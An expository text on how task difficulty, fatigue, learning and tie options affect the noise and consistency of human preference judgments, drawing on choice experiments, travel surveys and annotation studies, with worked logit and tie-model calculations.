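Suppose the household robot offers three speeds, 4, 4.5 and 5.5 metres per second, to a user who likes 3 best and loses 1 unit of utility for each metre per second of difference from 3. The utilities are −1, −1.5 and −2.5. With a scale of 1, the user would choose these speeds 55%, 33% and 12% of the time, so the entropy is 0.55 × 0.60 + 0.33 × 1.10 + 0.12 × 2.10, or about 0.95. Removing the speed of 4 reduces the entropy to 0.58. A choice between the nearly equal speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 has an entropy of 0.69, almost the maximum for two options.

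Entropy therefore captures the number of options and how close their utilities are. But with two options and a fixed scale, it depends only on the utility gap. It is the same for plans A and B as for A and C, so it can't explain why one comparison is harder.

Swait and Adamowicz applied their model to several data sets on private and public goods. They found that complexity systematically affected the results and ignoring it significantly biased the estimated preferences.

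An extra option can also push people towards a particular answer. Suppose a person can't tell whether X or Y is better, but can see that Y beats a third option, Z. In Shubatt and Yang's model, this person will lean towards Y even if X is better, because beating Z is some evidence that Y is good. Marketing researchers call this the decoy effect. Lowering the scale can't represent this effect, because it only moves choices closer to an even split. Other people respond to extra options by not choosing at all, as Tversky and Shafir found in experiments that Swait and Adamowicz describe.

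### An index of difficulty for lotteries

Enke and Shubatt wanted to predict how hard a choice between two lotteries would be from its features alone. Of the 46 features they tested, the best predictor of errors was excess dissimilarity. This is the average difference between the two lotteries' payouts when each lottery's payouts are lined up from worst to best, minus the difference between their average payouts. For example, an 80% chance of $20 is worth $16 on average, and a 70% chance of $21 is worth $14.70. Their lined-up payouts differ by $2.70 on average and their average payouts differ by $1.30, so the excess is $1.40. If the second lottery is instead a 21% chance of $70, it is still worth $14.70 on average, but the lined-up payouts differ by $22.30 on average, so the excess is $21.

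They then built an index of the expected error rate from excess dissimilarity, the gap in average payout and a few other features. Replacing the 70% chance of $21 with the 21% chance of $70 raises the expected error rate by about 12 percentage points, even though the gap in average payout stays at $1.30. Losses, larger payouts and more possible outcomes also raise it. The rate is about 7 points lower when one lottery is clearly better.

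The index also predicted inconsistency in choices where people followed their own tastes. In one dataset, people answered each question five times in a row, and the share who changed their answer at least once was 35 percentage points higher on the hardest problems than on the simplest. Enke and Shubatt leave open whether these switches were errors or deliberate. Many of Agranov and Ortoleva's participants switched on purpose.

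Enke and Shubatt's choice model fitted 14% better when they let its scale depend on the complexity of the problem. All of prospect theory, the standard account of how people distort gains, losses and probabilities, gave a smaller improvement. A model with a fixed scale predicts too many mistakes on easy problems and too few on hard ones.

This kind of noise doesn't average out, and an analyst can mistake it for a preference. Suppose people care only about average payout and choose between a lottery and a sure payment slightly smaller than the lottery's average payout. As the lottery becomes harder to value, their choices move towards an even split, so fewer of them choose the lottery. An analyst who assumes a fixed noise scale will conclude that they dislike risk. If the sure payment were larger than the lottery's average payout, the same noise would make them seem to enjoy risk. Similarly,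 if annotators find long chatbot responses harder to judge, and the long ones are usually better, assuming a fixed noise scale could make annotators seem to value length less than they do.

All of this assumes that difficulty makes people's answers noisier. Enke and Shubatt found little sign that people instead dislike complicated options. When participants had to say whether a lottery or a sure payment had the higher average payout, they picked complex lotteries about as often as simple ones overall. They picked complex lotteries less often than simple ones when the lottery was the right answer and more often when it was wrong, as one would expect from noise.

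People may also switch to a simpler rule. Georgalos and Nabil (2025), in *Testing Models of Complexity Aversion*, reanalysed a lottery experiment and measured complexity by the number of possible outcomes. For most participants, the best model had people choosing from a toolbox of strategies, which suggests that they resort to rules of thumb when a choice is extremely complex. A phone customer who always picks the lowest monthly fee will choose plan A over plan C every time and lose $11.30 a month. Test–retest agreement would be perfect, and a high scale would fit the answers well, but the estimated utilities would be wrong. If different people use different shortcuts, their errors could look like random noise when averaged.

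### Long videos and texts

Someone comparing two videos or two long texts has to notice their attributes, then remember those of one option while looking at the other, whereas lotteries and phone plans have their attributes listed on the screen. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, interviewed 12 people who had compared 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving a can from one table to another. One participant had missed a small collision between the can and the table. Another assumed at first that the robot must never knock a can over, but changed his priorities after seeing it pick up a can it had knocked over.

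In a later experiment, Lyu and colleagues asked 21 people which features they had overlooked while using an ordinary interface that showed two videos side by side. Nobody had overlooked collisions, but seven had overlooked the arm's speed and eight the angle between the gripper and the can. Most had not considered contact force or power use, which are not visible in a video. None of the movements lasted more than eight seconds, so difficulty remembering long recordings probably wasn't the main problem.

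Unlike ordinary noise, overlooking a feature may leave a respondent's answers consistent. If they never notice how the robot holds the can, the robot will learn that they don't care about its grip. Readers can also miss things if they stop before the end of a response, as people often did in the mouse-tracking study by de Langis and colleagues. But longer responses also differ in content, so measuring the effect of length itself would require pairs that vary in length but have the same utility gap, which neither study used.

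### Measuring effort

Researchers can ask respondents how much mental effort a query took. The most widely used questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. Some researchers average the six ratings, and others weight them by how much each one mattered to the respondent. People usually fill in the questionnaire after a whole block of queries, so it is better for comparing interfaces than for comparing individual queries.

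Response time is available for every query, and Shubatt and Yang found that it rose as trade-offs became stronger. But it also includes reading time and any daydreaming. Swait and Adamowicz consider both response time and self-reports weak proxies for the mental capacity a choice uses.

Another option is to ask people how likely they are to be wrong. In Enke and Shubatt's task with right answers, participants estimated an 18% chance of error on average, but they were wrong 27% of the time. Their estimates still had a correlation of 0.49 with real difficulty across problems. A researcher could therefore use such estimates to find the harder queries, but not to measure error rates.

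### More consistent answers, but slower ones

Lyu and colleagues built FARPLS, a system meant to make robot videos easier to compare. It marks key moments such as collisions, so that people can replay them side by side, and draws charts showing where a movement is unusual. It also shows clearly different movements first and gives people feedback on their consistency. In an experiment with 42 people, half used FARPLS and half used the ordinary interface. Everyone judged 105 different pairs and ten repeats.

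| | Ordinary interface | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to a repeated pair | 79% | 89% |
| Total time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Mental challenge (1–7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Confidence (1–7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |

The differences in consistency and time were statistically significant, but those in mental challenge and confidence were not. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the aids improved consistency without adding to cognitive load. However, they measured load with a single question, and an experiment with 21 people in each group could easily have missed a moderate difference. People using FARPLS also worked 39% longer, so they put in more effort in total even if the mental challenge was the same.

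The researchers tested all of the system's features together, so it is also unclear which ones helped. The order of the pairs may explain some of the improvement. FARPLS started with pairs whose movements were clearly different, and the repeats came from pairs the participant had already judged, so its users may have had easier repeats.

Whether the extra consistency is worth the extra time depends on what else the respondent could do with that time. At the ordinary interface's pace, people could have answered 39% more queries in 1,877 seconds. The agreement formula implies that they chose the option they favoured 88% of the time on the ordinary interface and 94% of the time with FARPLS. In information theory, an answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question provides one bit if it is always right and zero bits if it is a coin flip. By this measure, each answer provides 0.47 bits on the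 ordinary interface and 0.68 bits with FARPLS, or about 44% more.

The gain in accuracy therefore roughly made up for the extra time the aids took, though the sample is far too small to show whether it did slightly more or less than that. The calculation treats all pairs as equally hard and assumes that more queries are available. Faster, noisier answers may do just as well when there are plenty of queries, but more careful answers are worth the extra time if a robot has only a few movements to show or each one is expensive to record.

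A better reason to use such aids may be that extra answers can't make up for a feature respondents never notice. But someone who sees a chart of power use may start to care about power use only because the chart is there. Their answers could then become more consistent while moving away from what they would want from a robot at home. Lyu and colleagues did not train a robot on the answers, so their experiment can't show whether more consistent answers would have produced behaviour that people liked better.

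## Learning and fatigue over a series of questions

How reliably someone answers a query can also depend on when it comes in the session. Respondents are still learning the task at first, and may get tired or bored later. Learning should raise the scale and fatigue should lower it, so a query might get a noisier answer if it comes first or last in a series of 20 than if it comes tenth. *Not bored yet* (Hess, Hensher and Daly, 2012) treats tiredness and boredom as one effect, because both make answers noisier and an analyst can't tell them apart in practice.

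In *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015) describe how people learn both how the survey works and what they want. Someone who has never thought about the survival of a rare trout may need a few questions to get used to the format, and a few more to decide how much its survival is worth to them. The second kind of learning changes the person's utilities as well as the noise in their answers. The economist Charles Plott argued that people form stable preferences through such practice. If he is right, analysts should trust early answers less than late ones.

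### Estimating the scale at each position

To look for these effects, an analyst can give each position in the sequence its own scale:

P(A at position t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−scale at t × gap))

The analyst sets the scale at one position to 1 and estimates the others relative to it. Suppose people facing a gap of 1 choose the better option 73% of the time at the first position, 82% at the fifth and 62% at the fifteenth. The scales are then 1, 1.5 and 0.5, which suggests learning followed by fatigue.

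This gives only the net effect at each position. A flat line could mean that nothing changed, that learning and fatigue cancelled out, or that some people improved while others got worse. The model also assumes that utilities stay the same across positions. As with Ana and Ben, the analyst can't tell whether people care less about everything or choose more carelessly. If people came to care more about price alone, a change of scale wouldn't capture it, and the analyst would need to estimate separate weights for each position.

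The order of the queries must also be random. If everyone answers the same queries in the same order and the hardest comes last, the scale will fall at the end even if nobody is tired. When each respondent gets a different random order, every position has the same mix of easy and hard queries on average. Hess and colleagues doubt that most earlier studies of fatigue met this condition.

### Conflicting results from travel surveys

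Researchers who worry about fatigue often cite Bradley and Daly (1994), in *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue*. They analysed a survey for Dutch Railways in which 234 people chose between pairs of train services that differed in fare, travel time, number of transfers and comfort. Most people answered between 10 and 16 queries. Bradley and Daly had already reported the scale at each position in a conference paper, *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis* (1992). The last column of this table shows what their estimates imply for a choice that people would get "right" 80% of the time at the second position:

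| Position | Scale | Chance of choosing the better option |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.74 | 73% |
| 8 | 0.69 | 72% |
| 11 | 0.62 | 70% |
| 13 | 0.36 | 62% |
| 15 and later | 0.24 | 58% |

The decline wasn't perfectly steady, as the scale was 1.22 at the third position and 0.59 at the fourteenth. The table omits the first position because everyone began with a warm-up query in which one service was clearly superior. The scale for that query was 3.39, so an analyst who used it as the baseline would think that people became more than three times as noisy between the first query and the second, when only the difficulty had changed.

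Although the noise grew, the estimated trade-offs hardly changed. The estimated weights imply that travellers would pay about 11.6 guilders to save an hour, whether the model's scale is fixed or varies.

Daly later helped to re-examine the result. With Hess and Hensher, he analysed five surveys from Britain, Denmark, Australia and the United States, which they split into nine samples. Respondents answered up to 8, 15 or 16 queries about journeys, in random order. These are the results from the simpler of the two models they used, for eight of the samples:

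| Sample | People | Queries each | Scale at the last query (first = 1) | Significantly different from 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, first sample | 1,563 | 8 | 1.00 | No |
| Atlanta, second sample | 1,146 | 8 | 1.17 | Yes |
| Atlanta, third sample | 1,110 | 8 | 1.23 | Yes |
| British rail travel | 397 | 15 | 1.61 | No |
| Danish commuters | 472 | up to 8 | 1.21 | No |
| Danish non-commuters | 1,725 | up to 8 | 0.61 | Yes |
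| Sydney commuters | 237 | 16 | 1.34 | No |
| Sydney non-commuters | 205 | 16 | 1.09 | No |

Hess and colleagues also found no fatigue and possibly some learning in the ninth sample, 304 commuters from another Australian city. Their more flexible model, which lets tastes differ between people, showed no general decline either.

The Danish non-commuters probably weren't getting tired, though they look like an exception. On the first query, so many of them picked the option on the left that travel time had no significant effect on their choices. These one-sided answers were easy to predict, which made the first scale misleadingly high. The scale fell to 0.35 at the second query and then mostly stayed between 0.55 and 0.85, so their answers were less noisy at the end than at the second query.

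Comparing the last query with the first could also hide fatigue if the first is unusually hard and people improve a lot straight away. In that case the scale should rise quickly and then fall slowly. In the British survey it fell from a peak of 2.06 at the twelfth query to 1.61 at the fifteenth, but among the Sydney commuters it was highest at the end.

As in the Dutch survey, letting the scale vary barely changed the estimated trade-offs. In the third Atlanta sample, the estimated value of an hour's travel was $8.12 with a fixed scale and $8.09 with a varying one. An analyst who only wants to know how people weigh time against money may therefore not need to model changes in noise, as long as people's priorities stay the same.

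### Explaining the difference

Hess and colleagues suggest that the Dutch respondents got bored because they kept seeing the same train services. The interview software gave each person nine services and showed them in random pairs until it could infer a complete ranking. This took about 13 queries, so each service came up around three times.

The software may also have created some of the apparent fatigue. Nine services make 36 pairs, so it presumably skipped pairs whose order it could work out. If someone preferred A to B and B to C, it did not need to ask about A and C. The pairs left until late would tend to be close together in that person's own ranking. But the model used one set of utilities for everyone, so it would treat a person's hesitation over a close pair as noise if the gap was large for the average respondent. Also, only people whose ranking was still incomplete after 14 queries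 answered a fifteenth, so the last scale describes a different group from the second. The software chose pairs at random, but from a shrinking list, so the mix of queries and people still varied by position.

Whether people answer by mail or online may also matter. Savage and Waldman (2008), in *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, surveyed one sample by mail and another online about high-speed internet service. According to Hess and colleagues, only the online respondents gave worse answers as they went on. Being able to put down a paper questionnaire and return to it later might help, but people who answer by mail may also differ from people who answer online. Answering online doesn't seem to be enough to cause fatigue, because scale rose in the British rail survey, which was also online.

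Other studies reviewed by Hess and colleagues found that people improve and then get worse. The turning point came after about six queries in one study and nine in another. In a third, people who got nine queries gave less noisy answers than people who got five, while the answers of people who got 17 were slightly noisier. A survey that stops at eight queries could therefore show only learning, even if its respondents would have tired by the twentieth query.

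Longer surveys don't always produce serious fatigue, though. *Respondent Fatigue in Choice-Based Conjoint* (2024), a talk at a conference run by the survey software company Sawtooth Software, covered three studies with 32 queries each. The researchers looked at how tired people said they were, whether they fell for trap questions and how well a model fitted their choices. They concluded that fatigue exists but has limited practical consequences. The talk's published summary has no figures, so it is unclear how large an effect they considered limited.

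### Different people, different patterns

Different people can also change in opposite ways, which an average can hide. Campbell and colleagues interviewed 624 people in Ireland about conserving five kinds of fish in Lough Melvin, a lake on the border with Northern Ireland. Each of 16 queries offered two conservation schemes, paid for by a one-off tax increase, and the option of doing nothing and losing all five kinds. They varied the order of the queries between versions of the survey.

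They compared the first eight queries, the next four and the last four, because this division fitted the data best. When they assumed that everyone followed the same pattern, the scale was 1.10 in the early phase, 1 in the middle and 0.88 in the late phase. That looks like mild fatigue. They then allowed for several groups, some with changing preferences and some with changing noise:

| Pattern | Share of respondents |
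|---|---|
| Same preferences and noise throughout | 66% |
| Different in the early phase only | 12% |
| Different in the late phase only | 2% |
| Different in both the early and late phases | 21% |

The stable group also made up 60–70% of respondents under most other ways of dividing the 16 queries. But the names that Campbell and colleagues gave the other patterns are misleading. They classified any difference in the early phase as learning and any difference in the late phase as fatigue, whichever way the answers changed. People who are learning should be less consistent at the start, and people who are tired should be less consistent at the end. In the final model, however, people whose consistency varied were far more consistent in the early phase than in the middle. They also appeared more consistent in the late phase than in the middle, though that estimate was too uncertain to rely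 on.

In the last four queries, the people whose preferences varied paid more attention to cost, and the average value they put on saving a species was not significantly different from zero. They may have stopped thinking about the fish and started looking for the cheapest scheme, which would make their answers consistent but misleading.

Changes of this kind affected the final estimates more than changes in noise did. The typical respondent's estimated willingness to pay to save one species was about €25 in both the basic model and the model where only the scale could vary, but about €40 in the final model, which also allowed some people's preferences to vary. Hess and colleagues probably saw little effect on trade-offs partly because they allowed only the scale to change in that comparison.

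The surveys therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. Most people seem to cope well with 8 to 16 short queries that keep showing them something new. A minority may change how they answer, and their effect on the average depends on how many there are, how long the survey is and whether their changes cancel out.

### Runs, sides and speed

Analysts who can't estimate a scale for each respondent often look for signs of disengagement in the answers. A bored respondent may give the same answer many times in a row, keep choosing the option on one side, or answer faster and faster.

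All three signs can have innocent explanations. If the options are assigned to sides at random, someone who answers 100 two-option queries carefully will still produce about three runs of five or more answers on the same side. The total for each side is more informative, because a careful person's total will fall between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time. But a strong preference for one side isn't necessarily due to fatigue. The Danish non-commuters favoured the left option most strongly on their first query, before they had any reason to be tired.

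Response speed is just as ambiguous. Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, cite earlier crowdsourcing studies in which people became faster and more reliable as a session went on. Their speed levelled off once they had learned the task. Because speed changes with practice, response time is also harder to use as a measure of preference strength.

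In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After some training, they worked through seven batches of 500. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Meanwhile, the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9. The increase was clearest for two students, who also produced more runs of five or more from the fifth batch onwards.

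The researchers consider this consistent with labelling on autopilot, but these runs aren't long. If labels come in random order, the expected average run is:

average run = 1 / (1 − sum of the squared shares of each label)

In the final dataset, about 15% of the tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which would give an average run of 1.6 identical labels if the tweets were in random order. If the shares in a later batch were 10%, 35% and 55%, the average would be 1.8, even if the students considered every tweet carefully. A change in the tweets, or in how readily the students called one neutral, could explain much of the increase. An analyst could test for autopilot by shuffling each student's labels within a batch and checking whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones.

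Working too fast doesn't explain the fall in agreement either. The typical time between labels dropped from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. But labelling sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth, after speed had levelled off.

Abdulmumin and colleagues found that agreement was more closely linked to scheduling. When all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, their agreement was 0.98. When more than a day separated the first label from the last, it was 0.65. The gaps grew over the project, from less than a day on average in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the seventh, which overlapped with the end-of-semester workload. Their effect is therefore hard to separate from that of anything else that changed over time. The students couldn't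 see each other's labels, but those who labelled the same tweets at the same moment may have been sitting together and talking. That would make the early agreement too high, and part of the decline would come from students judging independently.

### Hidden repeats

Agreement between people measures fatigue only indirectly, because two people can disagree even when each answers consistently. A more direct method is to repeat some earlier queries without telling the respondent and check whether test–retest agreement falls as the session goes on.

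Hidden repeats can also separate growing noise from a change of mind, if some of them fall close together and others far apart. Suppose someone favours A over B and chooses it 90% of the time early in a session. They might later become noisier and choose A only 70% of the time, or they might change their mind and choose B 90% of the time. Their answers to repeated copies of the query would agree at these rates:

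| | Two early answers | Two late answers | One early and one late answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing noise | 82% | 58% | 66% |
| Change of mind | 82% | 82% | 18% |

A researcher who repeats early queries only at the end sees just the last column, which can be ambiguous across many queries. Agreement would also be 66% if the respondent stayed as consistent as before but changed their mind about a quarter of the queries. Repeating some queries within the late part of the session would show whether the respondent had become less consistent.

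Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, had two experienced researchers from their own team judge whether uses of "rather than" in research papers were annoying or legitimate. The two didn't know when each paper was written, and some items were hidden repeats. One gave the same label to 61 of 80 repeated items (76%) and the other to 67 (84%), and their labels drifted little within a batch. But they seldom agreed on which uses were annoying. In a study with only these two annotators and no repeats, an analyst might have mistaken this difference in taste for carelessness.

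Agreement rates of 76% and 84% are more impressive if the labels are evenly split than if one label dominates. Someone who called a random tenth of the items annoying on each pass would repeat their label 82% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who called a random half annoying. Eighty repeats are also too few to detect a small drift. With agreement around 80%, a difference of less than about 18 points between 40 early repeats and 40 late ones could easily be due to chance.

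Both of these 2026 studies concern labels for single items, not comparisons. As with scores, a drifting standard can change someone's labels without changing which of two options they would prefer. But comparing two long texts takes more effort than labelling a tweet, so people might tire sooner.

### Session length and breaks

The travel surveys suggest that researchers don't need to limit people to a handful of short queries for fear of tiring them. But their results conflict on where to stop, so a researcher can't take a stopping rule from either survey. Among the Sydney commuters, the sixteenth answer was at least as reliable as the first. If the Dutch results held generally, a choice that provides 0.28 bits of information at the second position would provide only 0.02 bits from the fifteenth onwards, so it would take about 14 late answers to provide as much information as one early answer.

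These results also may not apply to people who compare chatbot responses for a living. The longest travel survey had 16 queries, while a batch of 500 tweets at 9 seconds each takes an hour and a quarter, and a pair of long responses can take more than a minute to read. Several teams found that people answer the first query differently from later ones, so a practice query at the start is an easy precaution.

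None of these researchers assigned breaks at random. The Setswana students took a month over their last batch and still agreed least on it, but they also had exams to prepare for and may have forgotten how they had decided together to treat borderline tweets. To find out whether breaks help, a researcher could give breaks to a random half of respondents, then compare how consistently the two halves answer hidden repeats.

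## "About equal" and "I don't know" answers

Most of the experiments described so far made people pick an option. Someone with no preference still had to answer, and the analyst could not tell that answer from a real choice. Many interfaces therefore let people answer "about equal" or "I don't know". But people give these answers for different reasons, and an analyst who assumes the wrong one will misinterpret them.

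### Reasons for not choosing

*Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) describes two student flats. One costs $290 a month and is 25 minutes from campus, and the other costs $350 and is 7 minutes away. A student might press "about equal" for several reasons. She may value the shorter journey at exactly $60 a month, which makes the flats equally good to her. She may have seen only photographs, in which the flats look the same. She may see the differences but not know how to weigh time against money. She may be missing information, such as whether the nearer flat is on a noisy road. Or she may not want to make the effort.

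A researcher can narrow this down by slightly improving one option and asking again. Suppose the rent of the nearer flat falls from $350 to $345:

| Reason for the tie | Likely response to the lower rent | A follow-up that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Equal value | Takes the nearer flat | Offer to pick one at random for her |
| Flats look the same | Doesn't notice any change | Ask her how the flats differ |
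| Can't compare them | Notices, but still can't choose | Ask whether she would rather pay $345 or $350 for the same flat |
| Missing information | Still can't choose | Ask what she needs to know, then tell her |
| Unwilling to make the effort | Presses the same button again | Give her a query with an obvious answer |

If the flats were equally good at the old rent, the nearer one must be better at the new rent, so a $5 difference should be enough for her to choose it. If she is still undecided, but would readily choose to pay $345 rather than $350 for the same flat, then the flats were not equally good at the old rent. Checking that she prefers $345 to $350 is necessary because she would also be undecided if she didn't care about $5.

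Economists have used versions of this test with real stakes. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Danan and Ziegelmeyer in which people could commit to a lottery, commit to a sum of cash, or keep both options open for a week. Committing to either added a small bonus. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that people who gave up the bonus to keep both options open could not compare the lottery with the cash. But someone who expects their mood or finances to change within the week might also give up the bonus to wait.

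Another approach is to measure how wide a range of values people are unsure about. Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer asked people to compare a lottery with a rising series of cash amounts and say at each step whether they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the cash, or unsure. Someone who can value the lottery precisely should be unsure at no more than one or two steps, so a wide range suggests that they can't. As Costa-Gomes and colleagues point out, people had no financial reason to report this range accurately, because their payment depended only on a single best estimate within it.

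Costa-Gomes and colleagues used a simpler follow-up in their first experiment. After each choice between two headsets, they asked whether the participant preferred the chosen one, found both equally good and picked at random, or had another reason. If the participant said the headsets were equally good, the experimenters picked one at random, so anyone who had a preference but claimed not to would risk getting the headset they liked less. The method can't distinguish people who are indifferent from people who like leaving things to chance, as some of Agranov and Ortoleva's participants did.

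Charging for the random draw helps show why people choose it. In an experiment by Cettolin and Riedl, half of the participants chose more than once to let a random device decide between two bets. About half of these people were never willing to pay a small amount for this, and about a third always were. People who pay probably want the randomness, while those who take it only when it is free may be unable to decide.

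### The Rao–Kupper model

The Bradley–Terry rule does not allow for ties. Rao and Kupper extended it in 1967 by adding a threshold, d, which is the smallest difference a respondent will act on. Bıyık and colleagues use the same formula for an "About Equal" button and call the threshold a minimum perceivable difference.

The Bradley–Terry rule is equivalent to assuming that the respondent perceives the utility gap plus some random noise, and picks A whenever the total is above zero. (The noise follows a logistic distribution, and the scale here is 1.) With a threshold, the respondent picks A only if the total is above d, picks B only if it is below −d, and otherwise answers "about equal". This gives:

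P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(d − gap))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(d + gap))

The probability of a tie is whatever remains. Writing a for exp(d − gap) and b for exp(d + gap), it is:

P(tie) = 1 − 1/(1 + a) − 1/(1 + b) = (ab − 1) / ((1 + a)(1 + b))

Since ab = exp(2d), this simplifies to:

P(tie) = (exp(2d) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

When d is 0, ties disappear and the formulas reduce to the Bradley–Terry rule. When d is 1 and the gap is 0, P(A) and P(B) are both 0.27, so the chance of a tie is 6.39 × 0.27 × 0.27, or 0.46. When the gap is 2, P(A) is 0.73 and P(B) is 0.05, and the chance of a tie falls to 0.22.

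| Gap | A, if forced to choose | A | Tie | B | Forced answers that one answer is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 46% | 27% | 1.15 |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 38% | 12% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 22% | 5% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 98% | 95% | 4% | 1% | 2.6 |

The last column compares how precisely the gap can be estimated from each kind of answer, using a standard measure called Fisher information. If people follow the model and the analyst knows their threshold, 100 answers with a tie button give about as much information as 190 forced answers at a gap of 2. The tie button helps because it provides information about the strength of a preference as well as its direction. Under forced choice, respondents almost always pick A whether the gap is 4 or 8, so the analyst can hardly tell these gaps apart. With a tie button, respondents will occasionally say "about equal" at a gap of 4, but are very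 unlikely to at 8. The improvement is small at a gap of 0, because an even split of forced choices already shows that the options are close.

Ties could help distinguish Ana from Ben, the two robot users whose choices look identical because Ben cares five times as much about speed and is five times as noisy. Suppose both say "about equal" whenever the difference they perceive is less than 1 unit of utility. When comparing 4.9 with 5.1 metres per second, Ana would then answer "about equal" 98% of the time and Ben only 38%. But this works only if they use the same threshold. If Ana's is a fifth of Ben's, their answers match again. The analyst can't work out the threshold in units of utility from the answers, so using ties replaces an assumption about noise with one about what people mean by "about equal".

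### Davidson's version

Davidson proposed a different extension in 1970. He kept the odds of A against B exactly as they are in the Bradley–Terry rule and gave ties a weight of their own, v:

P(tie) = v / (exp(gap/2) + exp(−gap/2) + v)

P(A) and P(B) have the same denominator, with exp(gap/2) and exp(−gap/2) on top. To get the same 46% chance of a tie at a gap of 0, v has to be about 1.72. The two models then disagree about larger gaps:

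| Gap | Ties, Rao–Kupper | Ties, Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 46% |
| 1 | 38% | 43% |
| 2 | 22% | 36% |
| 4 | 4% | 19% |

The difference matters most when an analyst deletes the ties. Under Davidson's model, deleting them doesn't distort the preference. At a gap of 2, people still pick A about 7.4 times as often as B, the same ratio as if they had been forced to choose. Under the Rao–Kupper model, deleting ties makes preferences look stronger than they are. At the same gap, people pick A about 15 times as often as B, because most of those who would have narrowly chosen B say "about equal" instead.

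Both models assume that how often people decline to choose depends only on the gap, so an analyst needs to know whether that is true before using either one.

### Conflict as a reason to put off choosing

Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, argued that people put off decisions when they feel torn between the options. In one experiment, as described by Shafir and colleagues, participants looked through 12 gambles and were then offered two of them. They could pick one or pay $1 to add another gamble drawn at random from the list. Some participants were offered a 65% chance of $15 or a 30% chance of $35, which involves a trade-off. Others were offered a 65% chance of $15 or a 65% chance of $14, where the first is clearly better.

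The 65% chance of $15 appears in both pairs, so the better gamble in the first pair is worth at least as much as the better gamble in the second. Someone who only wants the most valuable gamble has no more reason to look for an alternative to the first pair than to the second. But Tversky and Shafir found that people were more likely to delay a choice or look for new options when the conflict was greater, and that enlarging or improving a set of options could make people less willing to choose from it.

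The size of the gap doesn't easily explain this. The average payouts differ by $0.75 in the first pair and $0.65 in the second, so if utility were just money, either threshold model would predict slightly more ties in the pair with an obvious winner. As with inconsistency in Shubatt and Yang's phone plans, trade-offs seem to matter even when the gap doesn't change. However, people may pay for another gamble because they hope to find something better, not only because they don't know which they prefer.

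When a researcher forces people who can't decide to choose, their choices may still follow a pattern. In a study by Slovic that Shafir and colleagues describe, participants saw two gift packages. One contained $20 in cash and coupons worth $18, and the other contained coupons worth $32 and an unspecified amount of cash. Participants filled in the cash amount that would make the packages equally attractive. When they chose between these supposedly equal packages a week later, 88% took the one with more of whatever they considered more important, cash or coupons. Shafir and colleagues suggest that choosing this way gives people a choice they can easily explain.

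If people use a tiebreaker like this, a forced choice between equally good options can be highly consistent. Someone who always breaks ties in favour of cash will have perfect test–retest agreement, which implies a large utility gap under the Bradley–Terry rule.

### Forced and free choices between headsets

Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested whether people choose more consistently when they can decline to choose. They offered students at the University of St Andrews 26 menus, covering every combination of two or more headsets from a set of five. One group had to pick a headset from each menu, while the other could say "I'm not choosing now". One in four participants would receive the headset they finally chose from a randomly selected menu.

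The researchers called someone consistent if one ranking of the five headsets could explain all of their choices, ignoring the menus where they didn't choose:

| | Forced to choose | Free not to choose |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 55% of 75 people | 69% of 86 people |
| Second experiment | 60% of 53 people | 74% of 68 people |
| Both | 57% | 71% |

The difference is statistically significant only when Costa-Gomes and colleagues combine the experiments. It also arises partly because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. To allow for this, the researchers simulated people who chose at random from the same menus. Almost none of the simulated people were consistent over all 26 menus, but about 10% were consistent over the smaller sets of menus from which people in the free group had chosen. Subtracting these rates from those of the real participants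 leaves 57% for the forced group and 61% for the free group, a difference of only 4 points.

Being allowed not to choose seems to help mainly people who find decisions difficult. The researchers measured indecisiveness with a questionnaire that included statements such as "I delay deciding". Among the most indecisive third, 47% were consistent when forced to choose and 78% when allowed not to. Among the most decisive third, the rates were 70% and 72%. These figures aren't adjusted for fewer choices, and the adjustment would narrow the difference among the indecisive people if they declined more often.

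About a third of the free group declined at least once, and those who did declined at nearly half of the menus. They probably weren't just waiting for more information, because the rate of declining was similar in the first experiment, where participants could try out the headsets before their final choice, and the second, where they couldn't. People also didn't decline more often when the menu was larger or came later in the session, which counts against overload and fatigue as explanations.

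For about four-fifths of the people who declined, the best explanation was a model in which a person can rank some pairs of headsets but not others, and chooses only if one headset on the menu beats all the rest. For example, one participant preferred each of two headsets to two others but would not choose between those top two. An analyst could use most of this participant's answers to build a partial ranking. If the ranking were complete, the model would predict that nobody declines.

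The expected cost of declining was tiny, although Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe it as costly. In the first experiment, people lost £1 only if they were among the quarter who won a headset and the draw picked that particular menu out of 31, which works out to less than a penny per declined menu. That charge is too small to rule out that some people declined menus to save effort. A separate experiment with lotteries in Alicante found no significant difference in consistency between the forced and free groups, so the result may not apply to all kinds of choices.

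### Flipping a coin for a kidney

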